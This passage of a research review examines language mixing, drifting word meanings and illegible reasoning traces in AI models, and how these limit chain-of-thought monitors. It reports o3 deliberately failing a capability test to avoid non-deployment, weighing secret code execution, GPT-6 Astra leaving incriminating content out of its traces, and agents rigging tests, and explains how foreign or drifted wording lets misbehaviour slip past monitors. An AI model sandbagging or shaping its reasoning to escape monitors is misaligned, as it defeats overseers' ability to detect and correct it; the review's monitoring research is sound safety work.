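0.04 × [0.97 × ln(0.97 / 0.42) + 0.03 × ln(0.03 / 0.58)] ≈ 0.03

in reward, while the gain in accuracy is worth 0.49. The penalty is small because the reference model also writes Chinese traces often, so no single Chinese trace looks unusual to it. A penalty of this kind is better at stopping a model from inventing new ways of writing than at stopping it from choosing among languages it already uses.

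The switch also made the model worse at questions it did not practise. Accuracy on A questions fell from 55% to 11%, because the model now reasoned in Chinese on them too, and its Chinese reasoning led to refusals. The questions were of the same kind under both labels, so the model had not lost the ability to answer them, but selecting a language had also selected the behaviour that came with it.

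The researchers created that connection on purpose, and few ordinary models would refuse half of all questions in one language. They also found the language experiment harder to set up than their main one, in which the two ways of responding began with "I am Alice" or "I am Bob". In the main experiment, the same selection occurred in four models with 1 to 27 billion parameters. The language experiment shows that outcome rewards can select a reasoning language, but it doesn't measure how often this happens in normal training. It also recorded only the script each trace began in, so it would have missed a later switch.

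Still, there are weaker connections between language and behaviour. Li and colleagues found that some models, when reasoning in Chinese, judge people more leniently. If training on maths switched such a model's reasoning from English to Chinese, its moral verdicts might become more lenient without any training on moral questions. Researchers could check for this by comparing the model's verdicts before and after the training.

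### Language mixing in deployed models

In early 2025, users of OpenAI's o1 reported that it sometimes switched to Chinese partway through its reasoning, although they had written in English. Some commentators guessed that this happened because Chinese contractors had produced part of the training data, but outcome-based training could also cause it. Users could see only a summary of the trace, so they could not tell which language the trace itself was in.

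Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deceptive behaviour, has since measured language mixing in the traces of OpenAI's models. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), Apollo found that 0.55% of the coding model's reasoning tokens were in a non-Latin script, about 34 times the share for GPT-5 (0.016%). The share for a version of GPT-5.2 was 0.012%.

The foreign words often made sense as substitutes for English ones in otherwise English sentences. They were more common when the reasoning had deteriorated and the model was repeating itself. So even if some foreign words help the model reason, others may be a symptom of reasoning that has gone wrong.

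The share of non-Latin tokens is a rough measure of mixing. It doesn't count a switch to French or Indonesian, which use the Latin alphabet, and it may exaggerate a switch to a language whose words take several tokens each. An average can also be the same for a model that drops a foreign word into most of its traces and one that writes a few traces largely in Chinese. In a trace of 2,000 tokens, 0.55% is only 11 tokens, but a monitor could miss something important if those 11 tokens named the file the model was about to delete.

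The figures also don't show that reinforcement learning caused the increase. GPT-5.3-Codex differs from GPT-5 in many ways, and OpenAI does not give a cause. A writer in *The unintelligibility is ours*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, takes the figures as a sign that mixing had become worse than in earlier models. The writer also notes that few transcripts from OpenAI's recent models are public, so it is hard for outsiders to examine the mixed passages.

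OpenAI has since released stronger models that are harder to monitor for reasons unrelated to language mixing. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra has more control over what its trace looks like than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. A monitor could therefore learn less from Astra's traces even if they were entirely in English.

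## Whether mixing languages helps a model reason

If switching languages partway through a trace leads to more correct answers, reinforcement learning will encourage it, and a developer who wants single-language traces for a monitor will have to give up some accuracy. If switching is only a by-product of training, the developer can remove it with little loss of accuracy.

The claim that mixing languages helps a model reason can mean that mixed traces are more often correct, that a model does worse when it can't switch languages, or that a mixture can express something a single language can't. Evidence for one of these doesn't necessarily support the others. For example, if a model switches from Hindi to English because it reasons badly in Hindi, a trace entirely in English would work at least as well as a mixed one.

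### Where models switch

Wang, Lange and colleagues (2025), in *Language Mixing in Reasoning Language Models*, tested models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Google on exam questions from 18 subjects and on logic puzzles at seven levels of difficulty. Together the questions covered 15 languages. A program identified the language of each line of a trace. From the share of lines in each language (p₁, p₂ and so on), the researchers calculated the entropy:

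entropy = −(p₁ log p₁ + p₂ log p₂ + …)

The entropy is 0 if every line is in the same language, and it rises as the languages become more evenly balanced. With natural logarithms, a mix of 95% English and 5% Chinese has an entropy of 0.20, and a mix of 50% English, 30% Chinese and 20% French has an entropy of 1.03.

Models mixed languages most when the question was in neither English nor Chinese. For questions in Arabic, French, Hindi and Japanese, they often used English or Chinese in their reasoning, then usually answered in the language of the question. They also mixed languages more on harder questions. For a DeepSeek model with 70 billion parameters, the entropy used to measure mixing rose from 0.11 in elementary maths to 0.32 in high-school maths and 0.39 in college maths.

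This measure misses single foreign words because it counts whole lines. In their worked example, the researchers also average the language shares over a whole dataset before calculating the entropy, so a model that writes half its traces in Hindi and half in English would score the same as one that mixes the two equally in every trace.

*The Impact of Language Mixing on Bilingual LLM Reasoning* (Li, Xin and colleagues, 2025) examined individual switches between English and Chinese. The researchers gave QwQ-32B-Preview, an Alibaba model from 2024, the same 500 maths problems in both languages. It switched languages on 77.4% of the Chinese problems but only 0.6% of the English ones. In its Chinese traces, it used English for technical terms ("polynomial long division") and stock phrases ("wait a minute", "Final Answer"). It sometimes switched entirely to English when it was stuck, but often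 still failed to solve the problem.

### Mixed traces and correct answers

Li and colleagues also followed a model with 1.5 billion parameters through reinforcement learning. The share of its traces that mixed languages rose from 25% to 100%. At the start, mixed traces scored 0.44 on average and single-language traces scored 0.28. After 800 steps, the averages were 0.68 and 0.44. When mixed traces score higher, training that compares traces within a group would reinforce mixing. After 1,200 steps, however, single-language traces scored slightly higher. The published percentages are consistent with a sample of only 64 traces per checkpoint, of which just nine would have been in a single language at that point.

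*Think Multilingual, Not Harder* (Lin and Jurgens, 2026) analysed a much larger sample of 80,532 responses to questions in seven languages, including Hindi, Swahili and Yoruba. The responses came from three models with 8 to 14 billion parameters and 120 fine-tuned versions of them. The odds of a correct answer were about 1.5 times as high when the trace was mostly in English as when it was mostly in the language of the question. Mixed traces were more often correct when the balance of languages was more even, but less often correct when they switched languages more frequently. For example, a trace that restates a Swahili question in Swahili and then solves it in English has an even balance and few switches.

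These are correlations, and the difficulty of a question can distort them. Harder questions lead to more wrong answers and to longer traces, which give the model more chances to switch languages. A simple comparison could therefore make mixing look harmful even if it helps. Lin and Jurgens used a statistical model meant to adjust for such differences, but it can't show that the mixing caused the correct answers. The direction of the correlation also varies between studies. Wang and colleagues cite an earlier experiment on logic puzzles in which traces without mixing were more accurate.

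Lin and Jurgens then tried to teach models to switch languages better. Fine-tuning on mixed-language traces barely changed how the models switched. Fine-tuning them only to translate sentences into English, with no reasoning, made their switches less frequent and more accurate in meaning. It also raised accuracy in low-resource languages by 1.7 percentage points (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 3.1). This suggests that models often switch to translate a question into a language they reason in better.

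### What happens when a model can't switch

To test whether switching languages improves accuracy, Li and colleagues prevented QwQ-32B-Preview from choosing English words in its Chinese traces. Its accuracy on the Chinese maths problems fell by 5.6 percentage points (p = 0.0017). But on 118 questions from China's university entrance exam, blocking English made it more accurate. The researchers suggest that the model handles these questions better in Chinese but switches to English out of habit.

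The drop on the maths problems shows that access to English helped, but it doesn't show that mixing languages did. The model solved 92.6% of the English versions of the same problems, where it hardly mixed languages, and 90.6% of the Chinese versions with mixing allowed. On 30 harder competition problems, it solved 53% in English and 37% in Chinese.

Li and colleagues acknowledge that a hard restriction such as this block may itself reduce accuracy. A model about to write "Final Answer" has to continue with a Chinese phrase to which it assigns a lower probability, and this may lead it into unfamiliar text. A useful control would be to ban some common Chinese words instead and measure how far accuracy falls.

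Wang and colleagues ran a broader version of this experiment by restricting traces to certain scripts. They used the logic puzzles and three DeepSeek models with 14 to 70 billion parameters. These are the average shares of puzzles solved:

| Language of puzzle | No restriction | Puzzle's own script | Latin script only | Chinese characters only | Latin and Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 31% | 29% | 45% | 41% | 40% |
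| Hindi | 35% | 5% | 59% | 39% | 57% |
| Japanese | 32% | 33% | 53% | 31% | 45% |
| English | 83% | 82% | 82% | 57% | 82% |
| French | 70% | 71% | 71% | 51% | 71% |
| Chinese | 66% | 65% | 56% | 65% | 66% |

On Arabic, Hindi and Japanese puzzles, the models did much better when they had to write in Latin script than when they could use any script. Also allowing Chinese characters did not improve results further on average. On English, French and Chinese puzzles, keeping to the puzzle's own script made almost no difference. In these tests, the choice of script affected how well the models did, but combining scripts helped little.

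In one large exception, the model with 32 billion parameters solved 49% of Arabic puzzles in Latin script alone and 81% when it could use both Arabic script and Chinese characters. The other two models showed no such advantage. The method also can't rule out all mixing, since a trace in Latin script could still combine English and French.

### Predicting which switches are useful

Some language switches might help a model, while others might hurt it. To test this, Li and colleagues continued the same trace twice from a given point, once with a switch and once without, and compared the final answers. They did this 2,670 times on the university entrance questions. The switch made no difference in 76% of cases, turned a wrong answer into a right one in 14%, and did the reverse in 10%.

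The researchers then trained a probe, a small network that takes the model's internal numbers as input, to predict whether switching languages would help. They used its predictions to block or force switches as the model wrote. Averaged over five random divisions of the data, accuracy rose by 1.6 percentage points on the maths problems and 2.9 on the entrance questions. But each test set contained only a fifth of the problems, so the average gains were fewer than two of 100 maths problems and less than one of 24 entrance questions.

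Forcing a change of wording partway through a trace can change the final answer even if the language stays the same. A probe that chose between two Chinese phrasings might find just as many useful changes. Without that comparison, the small gains can't be attributed to switching languages.

### Traces mixed on purpose

Son, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Pushing on Multilingual Reasoning Models with Language-Mixed Chain-of-Thought*, designed a mixture for Korean questions. They had a larger model, Qwen3-32B, write traces that reasoned mostly in English but kept names, quotations and key terms in Korean. They discarded traces in which fewer than 5% or more than 20% of the characters were Korean. They then fine-tuned two small models on traces in English, in Korean or in this mixture, with these scores:

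| Model and test | English traces | Korean traces | Mixed traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B, Korean language and culture | 50.3 | 40.6 | 54.9 |
| Gemma-3-4B, maths | 48.1 | 25.6 | 55.8 |
| Gemma-3-4B, general exams | 52.2 | 42.5 | 53.0 |
| Kanana-1.5-8B, Korean language and culture | 66.2 | 67.2 | 74.6 |
| Kanana-1.5-8B, maths | 60.5 | 31.8 | 57.4 |
| Kanana-1.5-8B, general exams | 64.0 | 53.4 | 64.4 |

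The mixture did best in five of the six comparisons, though its lead on the general exams was under one point. Son and colleagues explain that a model reasoning only in English tends to mistranslate the Korean question and may drift off topic as it loses track of the original wording, while a model reasoning only in Korean keeps the wording but reasons less well.

The maths results conflict. The scores are consistent with a test of 129 problems, which would mean that Gemma solved about ten more problems with mixed-language traces than with English-only ones, while Kanana solved four fewer. The researchers evaluated each version only once, so these differences could partly be luck. They later trained models with up to 35 billion parameters on mixed traces, but compared the three kinds of trace only on these two small models.

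This result also came from fine-tuning on traces that followed a fixed recipe. It shows that a well-designed mixture of languages can help a model with Korean questions, but it doesn't show that the mixing that appears during reinforcement learning helps too.

### Whether one language could do the same work

Examples are the main support for the claim that a mixture of languages can express something one language can't. Li and colleagues point to the English word "undefined", which QwQ-32B-Preview used in a Chinese trace about division by zero. The word takes one token, while each of its two Chinese equivalents takes two and can also mean something else, such as "meaningless". This is at most a reason to prefer the English word, which a trace entirely in English could also use.

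The Korean experiment is better evidence because the mixture beat both single languages, with both models, on questions about Korean language and culture. A Korean term may carry details that its English translation loses. Alternatively, the cause may be the model's training rather than a limit on what English can express, since a model may have learned facts about Korea from Korean text and recall them more easily when it writes the Korean word.

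Wang and colleagues used the logit lens to look inside the models for the cause of mixing. When the 70-billion-parameter model worked on Hindi puzzles, Latin script dominated most layers, and Hindi script appeared only in the last ones. On harder puzzles, Latin script became more common both in the layers and in the trace. The researchers conclude that mixing reflects a model's internal preference for certain scripts. This fits the idea that mixing is a by-product, but the correlation between the layers and the trace covers only seven difficulty levels, and some agreement is inevitable because the last layers produce the trace.

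Models may benefit from several languages without mixing them in one trace. In *ExpLang*, Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026) had Qwen3-32B attempt 30 competition problems once in each of twelve languages other than English. It solved 12 of the problems at least once, compared with 10 in twelve English attempts, although its average accuracy was lower in the other languages. They then let the smaller Qwen3-4B choose one language for each trace during reinforcement learning, at first with an extra reward for languages it seldom used. By the end of training, it had gone back to reasoning mostly in English and was slightly more accurate than models trained only in English (91.5% against about 91% on 500 maths problems). Any benefit from using several languages therefore came during training and didn't depend on the finished model mixing them.

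A model can also be trained on mixed-language traces first and then trained to reason almost entirely in one language. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Multilingual Reasoning Transfer via Progressive Code-Switching*, first fine-tuned models on traces with 30% of the lines translated from English into another language. During reinforcement learning, they gradually raised the share of that language needed to earn a small bonus from 10% to 95%. Across five languages, a model with 4 billion parameters ended with about 97% of its steps in the target language and solved 33% of a set of maths problems. A version rewarded only for correct answers also solved 33%, but reasoned almost entirely in English. With 8 billion parameters, the target-language version solved 38% and the version rewarded only for correct answers solved 40%. The two versions began with different training data, so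 the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of removing the mixture, but the loss of accuracy appears small.

### Do the results apply to the strongest models?

None of these experiments tested a leading model of 2026. Outside researchers would struggle to test one, because blocking a language requires control over which tokens the model can choose. A stronger model may reason well in more languages and so gain less from switching to English. But longer reinforcement learning could make language mixing common even if it helps only slightly.

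The direction of the switches matters too. These studies mostly cover models that bring English or Chinese into traces for questions in other languages, but in the OpenAI traces that Apollo Research examined, foreign words replaced English ones in otherwise English sentences. QwQ-32B-Preview mixed languages on only about three of its 500 English problems, too few to show whether this kind of mixing helps. A developer could test it by blocking non-Latin scripts in a leading model's English traces and measuring accuracy on hard problems. If accuracy didn't fall, the developer could keep the block during deployment.

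## Traces that become hard to read in any language

A translator can recover what a model wrote in Chinese, but other changes can make a trace hard to understand for every reader. Writers on the subject often call all of these traces illegible, but they differ in kind:

- A switch to another human language. In an English trace, DeepSeek-V3.2 wrote the Chinese for "at least".
- Shorthand. In puzzles about the order of events named after animals, the same model shortened "Dog" to "Dg" and "Fish" to "Fs".
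- Ordinary words with shifted meanings. OpenAI's o3 wrote about "watchers" when it meant whoever might be checking its work.
- Text without evident sense. In another trace, o3 wrote "vantage illusions parted illusions overshadow illusions illusions marinade".

Readers can work out "Dg" from the context. "Watchers" is easier to misread, because the sentence around it looks like normal English and a reader may not notice that the word's meaning has changed. The last example may have no meaning at all.

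*Towards a Typology of Strange LLM Chains-of-Thought* (1a3orn, 2025) lists six possible causes of such text. It could be a more efficient language, a random drift away from English, or an attempt to hide something from human readers. It could also be an accident that training reinforced because it happened to appear in successful traces. A model might use filler to move on from a failed line of thought by pushing it further back in the trace, or two learned habits might conflict. Deleting the odd text could help researchers distinguish some of these causes. Accuracy should fall a lot if the text is an efficient language, somewhat if it helps the model move on from a failed line of thought, and hardly at all if it is an accident.

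### Jose's study of 14 models

Jose (2025) tested 14 reasoning models in *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought*. DeepSeek-R1 attempted 100 graduate-level science questions three times each, without the usual multiple-choice options, which made them harder. GPT-4o scored each trace for illegibility. R1's traces averaged 4.3, and 29.4% scored above 7. The average was 4.6 for R1-Zero, 3.8 for Alibaba's QwQ and about 3.3 for smaller models fine-tuned on R1's traces. Jose added in a comment on 1a3orn's post that Grok 4 also wrote illegible traces and that, as far as Jose knew, only Anthropic's models did not.

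Jose also tested whether the illegible text helped the models. *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (Sullivan and Koller, 2026) reports that models did considerably worse when Jose removed the illegible parts of their traces. On its face, this means that the models could use text that people can't read.

Jose pointed out, though, that the deletion puts the model in a slightly unfamiliar situation, which may itself cause some of the damage. Jose also collected 100 attempts at each of 100 questions and found very little overall relationship between legibility and correct answers, although legible traces did better on some questions and worse on others. A model may therefore benefit from illegible text without needing it, if a readable trace would have worked just as well.

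### The same model on a different host

Many companies sell access to R1 on their own servers. The blogger nostalgebraist, who had used R1 a lot and found its traces fluent, suspected that one of these companies had set the model up badly. On a faulty server, R1 can lapse into strings of nearly random words, in its answers as well as its traces. One trace from Jose's data contains the words "Mom likes y'all base abstracts tot tern".

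To check, nostalgebraist (2026), in *R1 CoT illegibility revisited*, ran Jose's own code again with the same questions and the same GPT-4o grading, and changed only the hosting provider:

| | Original host (Targon) | New host (Novita) |
|---|---|---|
| Average illegibility score | 4.3 | 2.3 |
| Traces scoring 7 or more | 20.3% | 0% |
| Correct answers | 36.6% | 40.5% |
| Partially correct answers | 23.1% | 30.8% |
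| Incorrect answers | 40.3% | 28.8% |

The figures for the original host come from Jose's shared data. They match the published average but not the published share of extreme scores, and nostalgebraist could not find out why. On the new host, no trace scored above 5. The three that scored 5 were readable, and GPT-4o had penalized them for repetition and awkward chemical notation.

Both hosts apparently ran R1 in the same compressed format, which stores the model's numbers less precisely to save memory, so compression alone is unlikely to explain the gap. The accuracy figures indicate that the original host was at fault. On questions where its traces had been most illegible, 78% of its answers were wrong, compared with 48% on the new host. DeepSeek no longer offers R1 through its own service, so nobody can compare either host with an official version.

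Jose called the argument "pretty convincing" and accepted that the paper lacks good evidence for some of its claims. Jose also regretted relying on the hosts' labels instead of testing which hosts ran the model properly. Other readers had already complained that the grader gave high illegibility scores to reasoning that was legible but hard to follow.

R1's high illegibility scores therefore no longer count as evidence that outcome-based training makes traces illegible. The re-run did not cover R1-Zero, whose score is now doubtful too. Jose still finds the tests of whether models use illegible text interesting and thinks, though not confidently, that the results for QwQ may depend less on the host. Any test that used traces from the faulty host would need repeating. The re-run shows that R1 does better with readable traces, but not that the gibberish was useless once R1 had started writing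 it. Researchers could test that by cutting a trace off where the gibberish begins and asking R1 for an answer.

*What counts as illegible reasoning?*, a LessWrong post, describes similar trouble reproducing illegible traces in open models and also questions the use of language models to grade legibility. It reports that different judges gave inconsistent scores and might be penalising Chinese words that made sense in context, which would confuse language mixing with illegibility. In a further test, QwQ was given complete traces to answer from. The more illegible traces led to more correct answers, but the effect disappeared after accounting for trace length.

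### o3's unusual words

The evidence about o3 comes from OpenAI and Apollo Research, which had access to the raw traces, so it doesn't depend on an outside host. They compared the words in these traces with ordinary web text. 1a3orn reports that "marinade" was 8,344 times as frequent in o3's traces on science questions as in human text. Ratios like this are large partly because the words are rare in human text. If people wrote "marinade" once in every million words, o3 would be writing it about eight times in every thousand, which is still far more often than solving physics problems would require.

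In alignment tests, where o3 had more reason to hide its thinking, the ratio was lower, at 6,943. If o3 used such words to conceal its intentions, they should have been more common there.

In 2026, Apollo Research and OpenAI published a study of how o3's vocabulary changed during reinforcement learning meant to improve its abilities, before any safety training. The model used the words "watchers", "scoreboard" and "aggregator" more often as training went on, and increasingly used them to refer to something outside the task, such as the system that would score its work. A word such as "scoreboard" doesn't stand out as odd the way "marinade" does, and the researchers found these words only by reading many traces by hand.

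The model also used "Redwood" for almost anything to do with AI safety or testing, presumably after Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. In five alignment tests, it used the word more often than "OpenAI". The evaluator METR had seen the same habit in GPT-5 and concluded that GPT-5 wrongly thought Redwood Research was testing it. The researchers at OpenAI and Apollo suggest that GPT-5 may have meant only that somebody was testing it, in which case it was not mistaken. A monitor that assumes a familiar word has its usual meaning can therefore misread what a model believes.

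The traces from before safety training are clumsy, but a patient reader can follow much of them. In one, the model considers whether it can secretly run code and writes, "They can inspect vantage of conversation—they will know because I'm executing code". Long repetitions such as "disclaim disclaim illusions" were much rarer at this stage than in the finished o3. Bronson Schoen, one of the study's authors, concluded that safety training had caused the worst of these repetitions. This surprised Schoen, because the training included fine-tuning on traces and OpenAI had seemed to think it had little effect on legibility. The public can check Schoen's conclusion against only a few full traces.

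Even the earlier traces often don't show why the model did something. In the discussion of the study, *Metagaming matters for training evaluation and oversight*, Schoen writes that they are "compatible with many mutually exclusive stories" about the model's reasons. In one test, high scores would stop the model from being deployed. In its trace, the model goes back and forth between the idea that the test rewards cunning and the problem that a cunning model would look the same as an incompetent one, then decides to fail on purpose.

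One sceptic asked the finished o3 to explain a string of words it often uses, including "marinade", "parted" and "vantage". o3 counted letters, tried ciphers and looked for synonyms, then began repeating the string itself without connecting this to the question. If these words had a stable private meaning, one might expect o3 to identify it. Schoen objects that a model may treat words in a user's message differently from words in its own trace, so it might use them without being able to explain them.

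### The case for drift by default

Schoen argues that outcome-based training changes the meanings of words unless something prevents it. On this view, the model gives existing words new meanings rather than inventing a language, and its reasoning gradually becomes harder for others to read, as a person's private notes can. The evidence includes R1-Zero's hard-to-read traces and the non-Latin script in GPT-5.3-Codex's traces. In the comments on 1a3orn's post, Schoen also quotes Meta's report on its Code World Model. Meta observed that gibberish became rarer early in reinforcement learning because it usually received less reward, but could spread later if some successful attempts happened to contain it.

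Sullivan and Koller give the argument a mathematical form. They measure drift by comparing the model with an ideal record of how people write:

drift = average over questions x of Σ P(z, y | x) × ln( P(z, y | x) / π(z, y | x) )

Here P is the probability that a person would write trace z and answer y, π is the probability that the model would, and the sum covers all possible pairs of trace and answer. Suppose a person would write a certain pair 50% of the time. If the model would too, the pair adds nothing to the sum. If the model would write it only 0.05% of the time, the pair adds 0.5 × ln(1,000), or about 3.5. The total has no upper limit, because the logarithm keeps growing as the model's probability approaches zero.

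The reward depends only on the probability of the correct answer, added up over every trace that could lead to it:

π(y | x) = Σ π(z | x) × π(y | x, z)

If reward depends only on the final answer, a model could replace all its usual traces with strange ones and lose no reward, as long as the new traces led to the correct answer equally often. Sullivan and Koller prove that traces can drift arbitrarily far under such a reward. They also prove that fine-tuning on fixed examples limits this drift, because the examples specify the wording as well as the answer.

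The proof shows what can happen under the reward, but not what usually happens in training. The measure is also a poor guide to legibility, because a model that always reasoned in one plain style would almost never write most of what people write. It could score as having drifted a long way while remaining perfectly clear.

Sullivan and Koller's experiments give more direct evidence of what happens in practice. They found that drift arises when a task is so new to the model that strengthening its existing habits isn't enough to solve it. Separate training runs that began with the same model and data also drifted in different ways. This suggests that the odd wording doesn't only copy a style the model already knew, since separate runs should then have ended up with the same oddities more often.

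### The case for imitation

The sceptics answer that most odd traces resemble notes people write in a hurry. Most of the examples come from 1a3orn, who later read hundreds of traces from open-weight models, including DeepSeek-V3.2. DeepSeek trained this model with a small penalty for long traces. The model's traces often begin in full sentences and then become clipped, with missing verbs and no spaces after commas. This looks like a model inventing a compressed language to avoid the penalty.

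However, the abbreviations don't save tokens. "Dog" and "Fish" take one token each, while "Dg" and "Fs" take two. "Cat" and "Ct" both take one. One abbreviated passage took 92 tokens, but only 89 after 1a3orn restored the full words. If the length penalty had shaped the abbreviations, they should take fewer tokens than the full words. The model probably picked up the habit from human notes, since writing "Dg" does save a person keystrokes.

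The Chinese words in these traces sometimes contain typing errors that support the same conclusion. In one trace, a model wrote 也不知到 where the correct phrase is 也不知道 ("also don't know"). The last characters of both are pronounced *dào*. People usually type Chinese by spelling out the sound and choosing a character from a list, so they easily pick the wrong one. A language model doesn't type, so it must have learned the mistake from text that people typed. Such errors are rare, and each shows only where that phrase came from.

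A larger study, *Inherited, Not Invented* (Kou, Hou and colleagues, 2026), supports the idea that models inherit their verbal habits. It traced the word "wait", which many reasoning models write before they reconsider a step. It examined 18 models that had gone through reinforcement learning without first training on example traces, and whose base models hardly ever wrote the word. Accuracy on a maths benchmark rose by a median of 43 percentage points, yet "wait" stayed almost absent in 17 of the 18. In OLMo-3, a model whose developers released every stage of its training, the word appeared 0.04 times per 1,000 tokens after the first stage and 4.03 times after the second, which added reasoning traces to the training data.

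OLMo-3 already used "wait" before reinforcement learning, but the training raised its frequency from about 5 to nearly 13 per 1,000 tokens and changed how the model used it. Kou and colleagues gave the model partial solutions, some with an arithmetic error inserted, and recorded whether it wrote "wait" or a similar word soon afterwards. After training, these words distinguished faulty steps from correct ones better, but the model also wrote them more often when there was no error. A word that comes from human text can therefore acquire a somewhat different use during training.

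The two sides are therefore partly arguing about different claims. Abbreviations that save no tokens are good evidence against a new, more efficient language, but Schoen doesn't claim that one exists. They are weak evidence against drift in meaning, because a word's meaning can drift without any gain in efficiency, and "watchers" is not an abbreviation. 1a3orn regards words like "watchers" as jargon, which falls well short of a new language. But a few misleading words may be enough to hide what matters from a monitor.

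### What would settle the dispute

The sceptics accept that o3 is strange but regard it as an exception. They point out that models from Google, xAI, Alibaba, DeepSeek and others write traces much closer to ordinary English, and that several of these models are more capable than o3. GPT-5 shares some of o3's odd vocabulary, but it may have learned it from o3's traces, so it may not be independent evidence. Schoen replies that other developers may have trained their models' traces to be readable. nostalgebraist objects that this makes the theory too easy to defend, because illegible traces count as evidence for it while legible ones can always be explained by hidden training.

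A fair test of whether drift is the default would follow models from several families through long outcome-based training on hard, unfamiliar tasks, without rewarding or correcting the wording of their traces. At each stage, researchers would record what common words refer to, as the o3 study did, not just how often they occur. Drift would be the default if ordinary words took on new meanings in most of the models; otherwise, o3's drift would look like a product of one company's training.

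Researchers could also start one copy of a model on full sentences and another on clipped notes. Some sceptics think the starting style largely determines how readable a model's traces end up. If so, the first copy's traces should stay readable without any further pressure on them.

Existing commercial models can't provide this test, because outsiders rarely know what training their traces received, and sometimes the developers don't either. According to Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*, both OpenAI and Anthropic accidentally showed traces to the models that score training attempts. For Anthropic's Mythos, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, this happened in 8% of training episodes. A grader that is shown traces may give higher scores to readable ones, even if nobody asked it to. The readable English in Claude's traces is therefore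 poor evidence that traces stay readable without training that rewards readability.

The influence can also pass from one model to the next. Developers often begin training a new model on an older one's traces, and Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* warns that the new model could partly inherit any distortion in them. A developer could then truthfully report that it had put no pressure on the new model's traces, even though their style came from an earlier model whose traces it had graded.

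Developers would have to disclose what kind of training they did on reasoning traces, as well as whether they did any. OpenAI fine-tuned o3 on traces during safety training, and if Schoen is right, this made o3's traces harder to read.

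## What a monitor catches when the trace is not in English

A monitor may catch less misbehaviour when a model reasons in Swahili than when it reasons in English, even if the Swahili is fluent. The trace may contain less evidence of what the model is doing, or the monitor may be worse at reading it. *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (Guan, Wang et al., 2026) makes the same distinction for monitoring in general. A better monitor or a translator can help with the second problem, but neither can recover evidence that is missing from the trace.

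### What a trace can tell a monitor

Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, put this distinction into mathematical form. Let X be the prompt, Z the trace and O the output, such as a program. Y is the property that the monitor looks for, for example whether the program rigs its tests. The information that the trace gives about the output, beyond what the prompt already gives, is

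I(O; Z | X) = average of log₂ [ P(o | z, x) / P(o | x) ]

Here P(o | x) is the probability of the output given only the prompt, and P(o | z, x) is its probability given both the prompt and the trace. The trace supplies log₂ 2 = 1 bit if reading it doubles the probability of the actual output, and log₂ 1 = 0 bits if reading it leaves that probability unchanged.

Only some of this information concerns misbehaviour. Since Y depends only on the prompt and the output, the total splits in two:

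I(O; Z | X) = I(Y; Z | X) + I(O; Z | Y, X)

The information a trace contains about a program can be split into whether the program rigs its tests and everything else about it. A trace that plans the function names in detail but never mentions the tests may contain a lot of information about the program but none about test-rigging. Anwar and colleagues therefore conclude that a trace must be informative about the output to help a monitor, but that this isn't enough.

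This result qualifies the argument that traces are informative when a model needs them as working memory. If the model needs its trace to produce the output, I(O; Z | X) must be above zero. But the model might need to write down only the arithmetic, and could decide to cheat without needing to write anything.

Anwar and colleagues then compare an ideal monitor with a limited one. The ideal monitor knows exactly how the agent turns a trace into an output and exactly which outputs count as misbehaviour. A real monitor has to estimate both. Its errors about the agent make up the information gap, and its errors about what counts as misbehaviour make up the elicitation error. Both are zero when the monitor's estimates are perfect, and together they limit how much accuracy it can lose:

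accuracy lost ≤ √( 2 × (information gap + elicitation error) )

A monitor has an information gap if it mistakes a plan, written in Thai, to hard-code test results for routine debugging, and makes an elicitation error if it understands the plan but considers it a legitimate shortcut. Anwar and colleagues expect elicitation error to be the larger problem for current models, which are poor at hiding their reasoning in code. But if the monitor reads Thai badly, an information gap can arise without the agent hiding anything.

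A copy of the agent used as a monitor would have no information gap, because it interprets traces exactly as the agent does. It could follow any language the agent uses, but the developer would have to trust a copy of the model under suspicion.

### The same detection rate for different reasons

Suppose an agent cheats on half of its coding tasks, and the prompt gives no clue about which half. Honest traces never look like cheating, and the monitor never raises a false alarm. These invented figures compare three reasoning languages:

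| | English | Thai | Swahili |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheating traces that reveal the cheating | 90% | 90% | 60% |
| Revealing traces that the monitor understands | 90% | 60% | 90% |
| Cheating that the monitor catches | 81% | 54% | 54% |
| Cheating that an ideal monitor would catch | 90% | 90% | 60% |
| Information about cheating in the trace | 0.76 bits | 0.76 bits | 0.40 bits |

The monitor catches 54% of the cheating in both Thai and Swahili, but for different reasons. The Thai traces reveal as much of the cheating as the English ones, though the monitor understands fewer of them. The Swahili traces reveal less of it. If translation into English raised the monitor's understanding of the Thai traces to 90%, it would catch 81% of the cheating. Translation would do little for Swahili, because the monitor already understands most of those traces.

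The last row, I(Y; Z | X), measures how much the trace reduces uncertainty about whether the agent cheated. Before anyone reads the trace, that uncertainty is 1 bit, the same as for a coin toss. An English trace removes 0.76 bits of it on average. Anwar and colleagues prove that reading the trace can't raise an ideal monitor's accuracy by more than √(2 × I(Y; Z | X)), with the information measured in natural logarithms. This limit is loose. For Swahili it is 74 percentage points, but the ideal monitor gains only 30, going from 50% to 80%. The limit is most useful when it is zero, because it then shows that a trace with no information about the cheating can't help any monitor.

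### The English baseline

OpenAI's 13 evaluations, which cover 24 environments, are the most thorough baseline. In some, researchers change the task, such as by adding a hint, and the monitor must tell whether the change affected the answer. In others, the monitor must identify the steps a model took to solve a problem, or predict a property of the result, such as whether the model cheated in its code. The evaluations don't compare reasoning languages, so their results are best read as a baseline for English.

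In almost every setting, a monitor that read traces did substantially better than one that saw only actions and final answers. Models that thought for longer were also easier to monitor. The clearest exception was a test of sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users too readily, where monitorability was very low. The advantage of reading traces indicates how much worse a monitor could do if it understood nothing of a trace's language, since it would have only the actions and answers to go on. A monitor that misread the trace could do even worse.

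OpenAI also tried asking a model follow-up questions, such as whether it had done anything "sketchy", and showing the monitor the new trace the model wrote before replying. This improved monitoring, especially when the model had put little effort into its original reasoning. A developer could ask such a question in English about a trace in Thai, though OpenAI's preliminary experiments did not test this.

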